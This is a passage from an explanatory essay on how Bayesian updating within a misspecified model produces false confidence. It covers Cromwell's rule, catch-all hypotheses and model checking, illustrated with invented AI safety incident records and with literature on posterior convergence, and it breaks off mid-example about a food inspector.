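# Catch-all hypotheses and model checking as guards against false confidence

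## How updating on a wrong model produces false confidence

In statistics and risk assessment, false confidence is high certainty that a person or institution reaches by updating correctly on evidence, but within a set of possible explanations that nobody questioned. If the set leaves out the true explanation, more evidence will not add it, and belief may still settle firmly on one of the false ones.

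A catch-all hypothesis is the statement that every explanation proposed so far is false. Giving it some probability allows for explanations nobody has thought of. This is similar to Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to reserve probabilities of zero and one for statements that are logically false or true. In model checking, which the statistician George Box called model criticism, the analyst asks whether any of the proposed explanations would produce data like those observed. Both safeguards are relevant to AI risk assessment, where developers have to judge the chance of harms that have rarely or never occurred.

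### Bayes' rule and its terms

A hypothesis is a possible explanation of how some data came about, precise enough to assign a probability to anything an assessor might observe. The model is the whole set of hypotheses under consideration, together with those probabilities. A hypothesis's prior is its probability before the assessor takes the data into account, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. Its likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data.

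Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, turns priors into posteriors:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) ÷ [P(H₁) × P(D | H₁) + P(H₂) × P(D | H₂) + …]

Here D is the data, P(H) the prior of hypothesis H, P(D | H) its likelihood and P(H | D) its posterior. The sum in brackets runs over every hypothesis in the model. For two hypotheses, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. If the data are three times as probable under H₁ as under H₂, the odds on H₁ triple, whether the likelihoods are 30% and 10% or three in a trillion and one in a trillion. Because only the ratio matters, one hypothesis can come out far more probable than the others even when every hypothesis in the model fits the data terribly.

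The bracketed sum also makes the posteriors across the list add up to one, so when one hypothesis loses probability, others on the list must gain it. A possibility with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the evidence.

A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, regard this as normal in social science, where they have never seen a model that came close to capturing every systematic influence. They contrast the working scientist, who knows that the model is an approximation, with a fictional "Bayesian agent" that learns only by Bayes' rule and is certain that one of its hypotheses is the exact and complete truth. They write that, for such an agent, the truth must "be always already partially believed before it can become known".

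### Two invented safety records

Two small invented data sets illustrate the problem. Series A records 50 test periods of an AI system without a serious incident. The assessor assumes that every period has the same unknown probability p of an incident and starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the probability of 50 periods without an incident is (1 − p)⁵⁰, so the posterior is concentrated near zero. Its mean is 1/52, or 1.9%. The 95% upper bound, below which p lies with 95% posterior probability, is 5.7%, the solution b of (1 − b)⁵¹ = 0.05.

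Suppose that the true risk is 0.1% per period until the system's capability passes some threshold and 30% from then on, and that all 50 periods fell below the threshold. The quiet record has a probability of about 95% under this hypothesis, the same as under a constant risk of 0.1%, so it is not evidence for one over the other. But the constant-rate model excludes the threshold hypothesis, so that hypothesis's posterior stays at zero whatever the data. When the system passes the threshold, the assessor still estimates the risk at 1.9%, although it is now 30%. More testing below the threshold makes this error larger, since after 100 quiet periods the mean falls to 1.0% and the upper bound to 2.9%.

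Series B counts near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not, over ten periods: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 10. The assessor again assumes a constant rate, now using a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. With a prior vague enough to add almost nothing to the data (a density proportional to one over the rate), the posterior estimate is about 4 near misses per period, with a 95% interval from about 2.9 to 5.3, even though the latest count is 10.

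The estimate lags behind the series throughout. After five periods it was 1.8, and the next count was 4. After eight it was 2.9, and the next count was 7. This happens because the model assumes a constant rate, so the posterior depends only on the total count and the number of periods, here 40 near misses in ten periods. The upward trend in Series B, which ought to worry anyone, therefore has no effect on the result. The assessor would have reached the same posterior if the counts had come in reverse order, falling from 10 to 1, or if every period had had exactly four near misses.

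Series A fits the constant-rate model perfectly, so nothing in the data could reveal that the model is wrong. Only reserving some probability for unlisted possibilities would counter the falling estimate. In Series B, an analyst could detect the bad model by comparing the data with what a constant rate would produce.

### Where the posterior settles

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) found that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates as data accumulate on the best approximations to the truth that the prior allows, a set called the "asymptotic carrier". Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended this result to models with infinitely many dimensions, such as those for an unknown curve, and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. It does so even when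 the truth lies at a positive distance from everything in the model. Both results concern independent observations. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, gave conditions under which the same thing happens when each observation may depend on earlier ones, as in most records of a changing system.

"Best" in these theorems has an exact meaning. For each hypothesis, with label θ, Shalizi defines a divergence rate:

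h(θ) = lim (1/t) E[ log ( p(X₁, …, Xₜ) ÷ f(X₁, …, Xₜ; θ) ) ], as t → ∞

Here X₁, …, Xₜ are the first t observations, p is their probability under the true process, and f(…; θ) is their probability under hypothesis θ. E is the average over sequences that the true process generates. Dividing by t gives a value per observation, and "lim" is the limit of that value as t grows without bound. When observations are independent and identically distributed, h(θ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when the two are identical and increases as they become more different.

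Write πₜ(θ) for the posterior density at θ after t observations, and h(Θ) for the lowest divergence rate available anywhere in the model. Shalizi's theorem is then

(1/t) log πₜ(θ) → −[h(θ) − h(Θ)]

Every hypothesis that is further from the truth than the best one in the model loses posterior probability exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between their distances from the truth. If every hypothesis were further from the truth by the same amount, these differences would not change, and the posterior would concentrate just as quickly on the best hypothesis, even though that hypothesis would be much worse.

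A reasoner who considers only the model gets no warning that their confidence is false. A theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949 implies that a Bayesian agent assigns probability one to converging on the truth. Gelman and Shalizi point out that when the prior excludes the truth, the agent still takes the theorem to apply and gives probability zero to the data on which convergence will fail.

The harm from updating on a wrong model varies by case. Shalizi also proves that when h(Θ) is small, forecasts from the posterior end up close to the true probabilities, so a slightly wrong model may still forecast well. Some large errors also leave the estimate of interest correct. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that an analyst who fits a curve and wrongly assumes the scatter around it is normally distributed can still recover the right curve.

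A different mistake about the scatter has the opposite effect. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) ran simple regressions in which the analyst assumed the scatter was constant when it varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models of ever higher dimension. So even convergence on the least bad hypothesis requires conditions. Shalizi's conditions involve the true process as well as the prior, so an assessor who does not know the true process cannot verify them by inspecting the prior.

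Misspecification can also make the stated uncertainty wrong without affecting the estimate. Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, work through the simplest case, in which an analyst measures a quantity N times and assumes each measurement has variance V. The posterior variance of the average is then close to V/N, however much the measurements vary. If their real variance is much larger than V, the posterior badly understates the uncertainty. Shalizi's blog post *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) gives another example, in which the data have variance 2 but every hypothesis in the model has variance 1. The reasoner becomes certain of a distribution with variance 1, even though the observed sample variance is 2.

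### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Berk noted that the posterior need not converge when the asymptotic carrier contains more than one hypothesis. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, illustrate this with a fair coin and an assessor who considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. Each has a prior of one half. Both are false, and by symmetry they are equally far from the truth, with a divergence of about 0.02 per toss.

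Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Every toss therefore moves the log odds up or down by 0.405, so the log odds after any number of tosses are 0.405 times the lead of heads over tails. To give one hypothesis more than 99% probability, the assessor needs odds above 99 to 1. That means log odds above 4.6, which requires a lead of just over 11. The lead after 1,000 tosses is always even, so a lead of 12 is enough, for example 506 heads and 494 tails.

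A fair coin routinely produces leads of that size. The typical lead after 1,000 tosses is about 32 (the square root of 1,000), which corresponds to odds of some 370,000 to 1. Only the eleven outcomes from 495 to 505 heads leave both hypotheses between 1% and 99%, and Yang and Zhu put the combined probability of those outcomes at 27.2%, or 28.0% by the usual normal approximation. So the assessor has about a 72 or 73% chance of ending up more than 99% sure of a false hypothesis. That chance rises to 91% at 10,000 tosses and 99% at a million. The two false hypotheses are equally likely to be favored, so if two assessors each toss such a coin 1,000 times, there is roughly a one in four chance that they will both be more than 99% sure of opposite hypotheses.

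Worse hypotheses would produce certainty faster. If the hypotheses were 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, they would be about 25 times as far from the truth, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each toss would move the log odds by 2.2, and the chance of more than 99% confidence after 1,000 tosses would rise to 92%.

The assessor's forecasts also get worse. Before the first toss, with the two hypotheses at one half each, the forecast for heads is 0.5, the average of 0.4 and 0.6, which is exactly right. After 1,000 tosses it is usually very close to 0.4 or to 0.6, and therefore wrong, even though the assessor applied a valid rule at every toss.

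If one wrong hypothesis is better than the other, the false confidence goes away, but only in the long run. The method, in Yang and Zhu's words, "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". They change 0.4 to 0.42, which is nearer the truth than 0.6 and so must win eventually. After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still has more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of cases, and the risk of this error stays above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

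Whether this counts against Bayes' rule is disputed. Yang and Zhu acknowledge that one can hold that the rule correctly answers the question it is given, and that the polarised result is "user error" caused by leaving out the true hypothesis. The philosopher Bengt Autzen disagrees, arguing in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (2018) that data which favour neither of two false models should leave each with a probability near one half, or at least should not end in strong support for either.

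Autzen's own example uses ranges instead of single values. One model contains every bias towards heads and the other every bias towards tails, with a uniform prior over the values in each. In very long runs, the posterior for "biased towards heads" behaves like a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.9 a tenth of the time. Autzen grants that this assessor can avoid being misled, because the posterior for the chance of heads converges on 0.5, and anyone who looks at it will see that choosing between the two biases is a poor question. The assessor who considers only 0.4 and 0.6 can't make this check, because the model doesn't include 0.5. The "user error" defence is correct about the arithmetic, but it relies entirely on the choice of hypotheses, which Bayes' rule does not check.

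### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu used the coin example to explain the very high probabilities that biologists had been getting for evolutionary trees for two decades. A phylogenetic tree is a branching diagram of how species descend from common ancestors, and Bayesian programs estimate it from genetic sequences. The first such calculation, in 1996, covered five species of great ape and used 739 sites (positions in the genetic sequence). It produced a biologically reasonable tree with a posterior probability of 0.9999, which Yang and Zhu call uncomfortably high. Probabilities at or near 100% have since become so common that researchers often print only the lower ones. Yet the tree can change with the species sampled, and different assumptions about evolution can yield conflicting trees from the same data, even though those trees cannot all be right.

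Each hypothesis in these programs combines a tree with a model of how sequences change along its branches. The model is always a simplification, so every hypothesis is false, including the one with the correct tree. Yang and Zhu simulated sequences in which some sites evolved faster than others, then analysed them as if all sites evolved at one rate, the same kind of error as the constant rate in Series A and B. In one set of runs, four species had split from a single point, so none of the three candidate trees was better than the others. Their theory predicts that with enough data one tree will receive nearly all the probability, and that each of the three will do so in a third of cases. The simulation results matched this prediction.

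A second set of runs is closer to ordinary research. One of the three trees was correct, but the branch that set it apart was very short, and the analysis again used a single rate for all sites.

| Sites in the data | Runs with a wrong tree above 99% | Runs with the true tree below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% | 25.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

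Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 sites made a confident mistake about four times as likely. The analysis eventually favored the true tree as more sites were added, but a researcher with one data set cannot tell from the posterior alone which row of the table applies.

Yang and Zhu suggest that this is probably a major factor in the inflated probabilities, but they do not claim to have traced any particular published tree to it. They also consider a rival explanation, that neighbouring sites may depend on one another, which would make the programs overstate how much information a sequence holds. That should make the problem worse in coding genes than in the rest of the genome, where sites probably evolve more independently, but the evidence suggests the opposite. They do not think that better modelling will simply remove the problem, since the extreme probabilities persist after three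 decades of work on richer models of sequence evolution.

### How alarm falls one update at a time

In an institution, the same process looks like diligence. Suppose a safety committee reviews Series A as it grows. Its estimate of the risk per period is 8.3% after 10 quiet periods, 4.5% after 20 and 1.9% after 50. At every meeting the members check the new data, confirm the calculation and lower the estimate by the amount that Bayes' rule requires. The constant-rate assumption was made before the first period, and the members carry it forward each time they use the previous posterior as the next prior. Nothing prompts them to reopen it, because the data keep matching the model's predictions. By the fiftieth review the model gives a further quiet period a probability of 98%, and a quiet period follows. A member who objected to any single revision would be wrong, because each one is correct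 given the last. Meanwhile, the lower estimate may serve as grounds for testing less often or for building a more capable system, which is the one change that could take the developer past the threshold.

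## Cromwell's rule: keeping every possibility above zero

The assessor of Series A could never learn about the threshold, because the threshold hypothesis had a prior of zero in the model. Cromwell's rule forbids such priors, and Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, suggests adding it to the axioms of Bayesian reasoning. Under the rule, each value of a quantity with finitely many possible values should have a probability above zero, and a continuous quantity should have a probability density above zero across its whole range. The rule doesn't apply to logic and mathematics, so someone who has calculated the millionth digit of pi may give that digit probability one and the other nine probability zero.

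The rule is named after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650, begging its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In the best-known illustration, from Lindley's textbook *Making Decisions*, a decision maker should leave a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise even "an army of astronauts returning with samples" would not change the decision maker's mind.

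### Why a prior of zero never rises

A prior of zero stays at zero because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood, and the product is zero even when the hypothesis predicted the data perfectly. A prior of one is the same mistake because it gives every rival hypothesis a prior of zero.

People rarely assign zero probability on purpose. Lindley imagines a forecaster watching a long sequence of ones and zeros, certain that each digit independently has a ½ chance of being a one. After 100 zeros in a row, this forecaster still gives the next digit a 50% chance of being a one. A second forecaster allows that chance to be anything between 0 and 1, so learns from the 100 zeros. But if the digits alternate between 0 and 1, this forecaster also stays at about 50%, though anyone looking at the sequence would expect the alternation to continue. A third model, in which each digit may depend on the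 one before, handles alternation but fails on a repeating 011. Each model implicitly gives zero probability to patterns that the next model allows.

Lindley accepts that an assessor need not always use the largest possible model and may work with a simple one that has a probability near one. The assessor should be ready to abandon the simple model when unexpected data arrive. Lindley shows that this simplification has little effect on forecasts: if the simple model has probability 1 − ε, ignoring the alternatives changes any forecast by less than 2ε. Cromwell's rule also keeps disagreements open to evidence, because if one scientist is certain that a hypothesis is false and another thinks it possible, no experiment can bring them to agreement.

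### The arithmetic of small priors

A prior of one in a million means log odds of −13.8. If each observation is about 1.65 times as probable under the hypothesis as under its rival, it adds 0.5 to the log odds. The hypothesis then becomes at least as probable as its rival after 28 observations (13.8 ÷ 0.5 = 27.6).

| Prior | Observations to reach 50% | Observations to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 19 |
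| 1 in a million | 28 | 37 |
| 1 in a billion | 42 | 51 |
| 1 in a trillion | 56 | 65 |
| 0 | never | never |

Making the prior a thousand times smaller requires only about 14 more observations. Real evidence is uneven, so the actual number would vary, but evidence can still overcome a tiny prior, which it can never do with a prior of zero.

A tiny prior would also have helped the assessor who tossed a fair coin while considering only the chances 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose this assessor gives a chance of 0.5 a prior of one in a million and splits the rest equally between 0.4 and 0.6. The true hypothesis is then more probable than both false ones together in about 73% of cases after 1,000 tosses, and in 99.8% after 2,000.

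### When the first informative observation is the catastrophe

All this assumes that the observations favor the true hypothesis, which they don't in Series A. Suppose an assessor gives a probability of one in a million to the threshold hypothesis, under which the risk per period is 0.1% below the threshold and 30% above it, and the remaining probability to a constant risk of 0.1%. Quiet periods below the threshold are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the probability of the threshold hypothesis is still one in a million after 50 of them, and would be after 5,000.

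Once the system passes the threshold, an incident is 300 times as probable under the threshold hypothesis as under its rival. Yet the first incident raises the probability of the threshold hypothesis only from one in a million to 0.03%. A second would raise it to about 8% and a third to 96%, if no quiet periods in between lowered it. With a 30% chance of an incident in each period, three incidents take ten periods on average. If the developer cannot recover from the first incident, it will not be able to make the later updates.

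A prior this small also has almost no effect on decisions made beforehand. It adds only about three in ten million to the estimated risk of the first period above the threshold. A prior of 10% would raise that estimate from 0.1% to 3.1%, which might well change a decision to proceed. Cromwell's rule allows both priors. It ensures that evidence can still raise the probability of a hypothesis, but when the first evidence may be a disaster, the size of the prior matters too, and the assessor has to choose it by judgment.

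### The argument from betting

The classic argument for the rule treats a probability as a price for bets. If someone gives an event a 20% probability, 20 cents is their fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti called a set of probabilities coherent if no combination of bets at those prices would guarantee a loss. Coherent probabilities obey the usual laws of probability, but a possible event can still have probability zero.

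In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny published a stricter condition, which later writers call strict coherence. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes Shimony's definition, under which a bettor violates the condition by accepting bets that can at best break even and that lose in at least one possible case. On this view of prices, someone who gives an AI incident probability zero should be willing to promise a dollar if one occurs and charge nothing for the promise, which risks a dollar with no chance of gain. Kemeny showed that strict coherence is equivalent to following the ordinary laws of probability plus exactly one further axiom. Philosophers call the requirement that every possibility have positive probability "regularity".

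The philosopher David Lewis gave two other arguments in 1980. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the evidence, so it gives no answer when that probability is zero. And someone who starts by giving a proposition probability zero will, in Lewis's word, "stubbornly" refuse to believe it, whatever the evidence.

In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) rejects all three arguments. In reply to the betting argument, Easwaran denies that a bet must be fair whenever its price equals its expected payoff. A bettor can refuse one side of a free bet because it might lose and cannot win, without changing the probability. Lewis's first argument fails if conditional probabilities are basic rather than defined by division, because they can then exist even when the evidence has probability zero. That also answers the charge of stubbornness, since a proposition's probability can rise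 from zero when someone learns evidence that also had probability zero.

This last escape is of little use in risk assessment. The evidence consists of things like incident counts, to which any reasonable model gives positive probability. Such evidence cannot raise a probability from zero, so Lewis's complaint still applies.

### Objections from infinite sets of outcomes

The main problem with regularity is that some sets of possibilities are too large for every member to have a positive probability. Easwaran describes a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The chance that its exact center falls on the vertical line through the middle must be below 1/n for every whole number n, because the line lies inside a strip that takes up 1/n of the board. No positive real number is that small, so the probability must be zero, even though the dart could land there. The problem is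 general. At most ten mutually exclusive outcomes can have a probability of 10% or more, at most a hundred can have 1% or more, and so on. Such outcomes can therefore all have positive probabilities only if they can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …, and the points on a line cannot. Pruss reports in *Regular probability comparisons imply the Banach–Tarski paradox* that the philosopher Alan Hájek presses this objection and adds that some events may have no probability at all.

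Lewis and another philosopher, Brian Skyrms, proposed using infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Timothy Williamson argued against this proposal in 2007 with an example of two fair coins. Both are tossed every second for ever, the first coin starting at second 1 and the second coin at second 2. Let p be the probability that the first coin always lands heads. The second coin is also tossed endlessly, so its probability of always landing heads should be p too. The first coin's tosses from second 2 onwards happen at the same times as the second coin's, so the probability that those all land heads should also be p. For the first coin always to land heads, its first toss must land heads, which has probability ½, and so must all its later tosses, which has probability p. So p = p/2, and p must be zero even if infinitesimals are available.

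Defenders of regularity have to deny one of the equalities, as the philosopher Ruth Weintraub does. Others have objected that the two sequences are not truly alike, but Parker argues in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability* that this objection is mistaken. Easwaran prefers to let some possible events have probability zero and to record separately which events are possible. This approach needs a rule for ranking possible events above impossible ones, and in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, Thong (2023) offers a counterexample to the rules that Easwaran and others have suggested.

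Little of this affects a practical assessor. Pruss (2021) notes in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* that infinite sequences of tosses do not come up in scientific practice, and argues that ordinary probability can preserve enough regularity in the cases that do. Lindley's version of the rule for continuous quantities allows single points to have probability zero, so an assessor can give zero to a risk of exactly 30% per period, as long as every range around 30% has positive probability.

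### When positive probability near the truth is not enough

Even a prior that respects the rule can lead to the wrong answer. For a coin, a die, or a smooth model with a fixed number of unknown quantities, the posterior converges on the truth as long as the prior gives some probability to every neighborhood of the truth. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain why this guarantee does not hold for a die with infinitely many faces, which requires estimating a separate probability for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on.

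Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), constructed a prior for this problem that gave positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth. The true distribution was geometric with parameter ¼, meaning that the probabilities shrink by a constant factor from each number to the next. The posterior nevertheless converged to a geometric distribution with parameter ¾. This can happen because a hypothesis counts as near the truth if it is close on some finite list of faces. It can still be badly wrong about the other faces, and it loses much of its probability whenever one of them comes up.

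Bayesians answered, in Diaconis and Freedman's paraphrase, "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." So the two looked at a kind of prior that working statisticians had suggested. They considered estimating a fixed quantity from measurements with random errors, assuming only that the errors' unknown distribution is symmetric. The prior for the errors was a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for an unknown distribution, centered on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For some error distributions with three peaks, the estimate ends up near one of two wrong values, one on each side of the truth, each about half the time. More data do not correct this, although the plain average of the measurements would converge on the right answer.

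However, the same estimate converges when the errors have a single peak, and Diaconis and Freedman describe priors for the infinite die that work whatever the truth is. Later statisticians found general conditions sufficient for convergence. One is that the prior gives positive probability to hypotheses close to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a much stricter kind of nearness. These examples are therefore of little concern to an assessor with a simple incident model, but someone fitting a very flexible model cannot rely on Cromwell's rule alone.

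### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time in the long run, and likewise for every other probability. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that coherent forecasters who learn each day's outcome before making the next day's forecast must be certain that they will be well calibrated. The theorem covers any infinite selection of days, as long as the choice of each day does not depend on that day's outcome. The forecaster assigns probability one to the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency on those days shrinking to zero.

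Dawid describes a forecaster who names a median for each day's maximum temperature, a value that the temperature is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. For the forecaster, whether the temperature exceeds the median is like a fresh toss of a fair coin each day. If it does so on 80 of the first 100 days, the forecaster's own probability for a result at least that high is less than one in a billion. Anyone else would conclude that the forecasts are too low, but the forecaster must treat the record as bad luck and still believe that the temperature has a 50% chance of exceeding the next median. Dawid points out that shifting the forecasts to correct for the past error seems sensible but would be incoherent.

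The assessor of Series B was in a similar position. The estimate kept lagging behind the counts, but the constant-rate model gave no reason to expect the next forecast to be too low as well.

Lindley noticed that the certainty in the theorem is the forecaster's own. Someone who stays at 50% through 100 zeros is also certain of being well calibrated, because they gave such a run almost no probability. Someone else may disagree. No choice of prior can justify this certainty in every case, since Oakes (1985) proved that "self-calibrating" priors do not exist. For example, if an event happens whenever its forecast is below 50% and fails to happen otherwise, forecasts below 50% will always be too low and the rest will always be too high.

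Cromwell's rule is also in tension with coherence, because a coherent forecaster has to give poor calibration probability zero even though it is logically possible. Dawid concludes that ordinary coherence is too weak a standard of rationality, but that strict coherence cannot replace it because it is unworkable for continuous quantities. A broader model does make forecasts more likely to actually be well calibrated. If the model includes the true process and the prior gives weight to every part of the model, the forecasts will, under mild conditions, be well calibrated. If they are not, Dawid writes, "the whole model is discredited", though the forecaster has to step outside the model to conclude this.

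Gordon Belot turned results of this kind into an objection to Bayesian reasoning itself. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), argues that they make "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". An agent is open-minded here if, whatever has happened so far, some further run of data would persuade the agent that a hypothesis is true and some other run would persuade the agent that it is false. Such runs could alternate for ever, and the agent's opinion would then never settle. Belot shows that sequences which defeat an open-minded agent are typical, yet the agent must give them probability zero. *Pride and Probability* (2024) stresses that "typical" is meant in a topological sense, concerning how the sequences are spread among all possible ones and not how probable they are.

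One reply is to give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive events occurs equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Elga (2015) points out in *Bayesian humility* that the convergence theorems depend on this rule, so a Bayesian who drops it may doubt that convergence will happen. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that the modest probabilities proposed by Elga and others can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. *Pride and Probability* finds that success is topologically typical for several natural classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not.

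*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* offers the reply closest to practice, arguing that most of Belot's worry disappears when we ask what someone can learn from a large but finite number of observations. That seems right about Belot's sequences, which cause problems only in the infinite limit. The argument is less reassuring about Dawid's forecaster, who was in trouble after 100 days.

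### The hypotheses that nobody has stated

An assessor can follow Cromwell's rule for every hypothesis on a list and still leave the true one at zero because nobody has listed it. The threshold hypothesis can receive a probability, whether one in a million or 10%, only after someone has thought of thresholds. Evidence can raise that probability only if someone has also worked out how probable each observation would be if the hypothesis were true. Lindley's forecasters could move to a better model at each step because somebody had noticed the alternation or the triplets.

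## Catch-all hypotheses: probability for what nobody has proposed

A catch-all hypothesis is the hypothesis that every hypothesis on the list is false. It extends Cromwell's rule to explanations that nobody has listed. In Series A, the assessor listed every constant risk per period, so the catch-all covers the threshold hypothesis, risks that drift over time, incidents that staff fail to report, and anything else nobody has considered.

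Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, treat each hypothesis as a set of probability distributions over the possible data, and define the catch-all as the set of all distributions that belong to none of the stated hypotheses. Including the catch-all ensures that one of the hypotheses is true, so the model is no longer misspecified.

The name comes from Abner Shimony, who had also proposed strict coherence. In 1970 he suggested that scientists reason about a short list of "seriously proposed" hypotheses, add new ones as they arise, and let a catch-all stand for the rest. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) note in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that Shimony traced the idea of a growing list to Hilary Putnam and Harold Jeffreys, and that the statistician Leonard Savage had mentioned a catch-all earlier. Shimony advised against giving the catch-all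 a numerical prior, and most later writers have agreed.

### Why "something else" has no definite likelihood

Bayes' rule requires a prior and a likelihood for every hypothesis. An assessor might estimate a rough prior for the catch-all from how often similar lists have turned out to be incomplete. The likelihood is harder to estimate. When a hypothesis covers many distributions, its likelihood is the average of theirs, weighted by each distribution's probability within the hypothesis. The catch-all covers some distributions that give the observed data probability 1 and others that give them probability 0. Its likelihood could therefore be almost anything between 0 and 1, depending on the weights, which nobody has for explanations that haven't been thought of.

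The philosopher Wesley Salmon called the question "utterly intractable". According to Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Salmon's reason was that answering it would require predicting how science will develop.

Anyone can make a list of hypotheses logically complete by adding the denial of those already on it, but this doesn't help. In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff gives the example of the heliocentric hypothesis and its denial. The denial makes no definite prediction about stellar parallax, a small shift in the apparent positions of stars as the Earth moves, because some ways for it to be true would produce parallax and others would not. Ruhmkorff's second example is that modern humans evolved in Africa only, elsewhere only, in both or in neither. That list has always been complete, but as genetic data came in, the debate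 moved to how much modern humans had interbred with various archaic populations, and the four options were too coarse to compare on that evidence.

### A 5% reserve in Series A

Suppose the assessor of Series A sets aside a reserve of 5% for the catch-all and leaves 95% for the constant-rate model. Write r for the reserve, C for the probability of the data under the catch-all and M for their probability under the model. Bayes' rule then gives

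new reserve = r × C ÷ [r × C + (1 − r) × M]

With the uniform prior on the risk, the model gives n quiet periods in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), so M is 1/51 after 50 periods. The result now depends on C. The table shows three choices of C, none obviously unreasonable.

| Quiet periods | Catch-all makes each quiet period certain | Catch-all gives each a probability of one half | Catch-all copies the model's predictions |
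|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 0.06% | 5% |
| 20 | 53% | 1 in a million | 5% |
| 50 | 73% | 2 in 10¹⁵ | 5% |
| 100 | 84% | 4 in 10³⁰ | 5% |

After 50 periods the reserve could be anywhere from zero to 73%, and the data cannot narrow the range.

Gelman and Shalizi, citing a 2008 paper by Branden Fitelson and Neil Thomason, argue that including a catch-all would generally change the posterior substantially, even if someone could calculate its likelihood. The first column supports their claim, but the other two do not. In one, the probability reserved for the catch-all vanishes and the assessor soon returns to the original model. In the other, that probability never changes.

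Their claim is more convincing when the model fits badly. In Series B, no constant rate gives the ten counts, in the order they came, a probability above about 3 in 100 billion. If a catch-all gave them a probability of one in a billion, its own probability would rise from 5% to at least 65%. The correction can be very large, but its size depends on a number that the assessor has to make up.

The forecast also depends on what the catch-all implies about the next period, so a large reserve is not necessarily cautious. With the reserve that has grown to 73%, the estimated risk of an incident falls from 1.9% to 0.5% if the catch-all implies that the next period is also certain to be quiet. If "something else" instead means a threshold that the system is about to pass, with a 30% risk beyond it, the estimate should be 22%. Even the reserve that stays at 5% would raise the estimate to 3.3% if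 the assessor attached a 30% risk to it. An assessor who wants the reserve to affect decisions therefore has to choose both its size, which should reflect how often such models fail, and the risk that goes with it.

### Comparing only the stated hypotheses

Salmon's solution was to leave out the catch-all and compare the stated hypotheses with one another, since the odds between any two of them depend only on their own priors and likelihoods. Shimony similarly proposed setting up "a kind of 'local' universe of discourse" for each investigation and applying the laws of probability only inside it (quoted in de Canson, *The Nature of Awareness Growth*).

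Rowbottom objects that doing better than the stated rivals has no obvious connection with being true. For the assessor who tossed a fair coin but considered only the chances 0.4 and 0.6, odds of 370,000 to 1 between those hypotheses are ordinary, even though both are false. Rowbottom adds that even the comparison can go wrong, because scientists may not yet know what a theory predicts, and until they work that out the theory may look worse than it is. Mathematicians, for example, struggled for more than a century to solve Laplace's equations for the tides, even for seas of idealized shape.

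A safety committee deciding whether to proceed needs to know the probability of an incident. Even if it knows that the risk is ten times as likely to be 1% as 10%, it can't calculate that probability without also knowing how likely it is that both figures are wrong.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all without inventing numbers for it. Their example is a food inspector who assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of Salmonella infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it does not. The inspector tests five dishes, and all five are positive. This result has a probability of 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, for a careless one. If the priors were equal, the kitchen is now more than three million times as likely to be careless as careful. But five positives were very unlikely even in a careless kitchen,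 so the inspector thinks of a third explanation, that the test strips are contaminated and turn positive whatever they touch.

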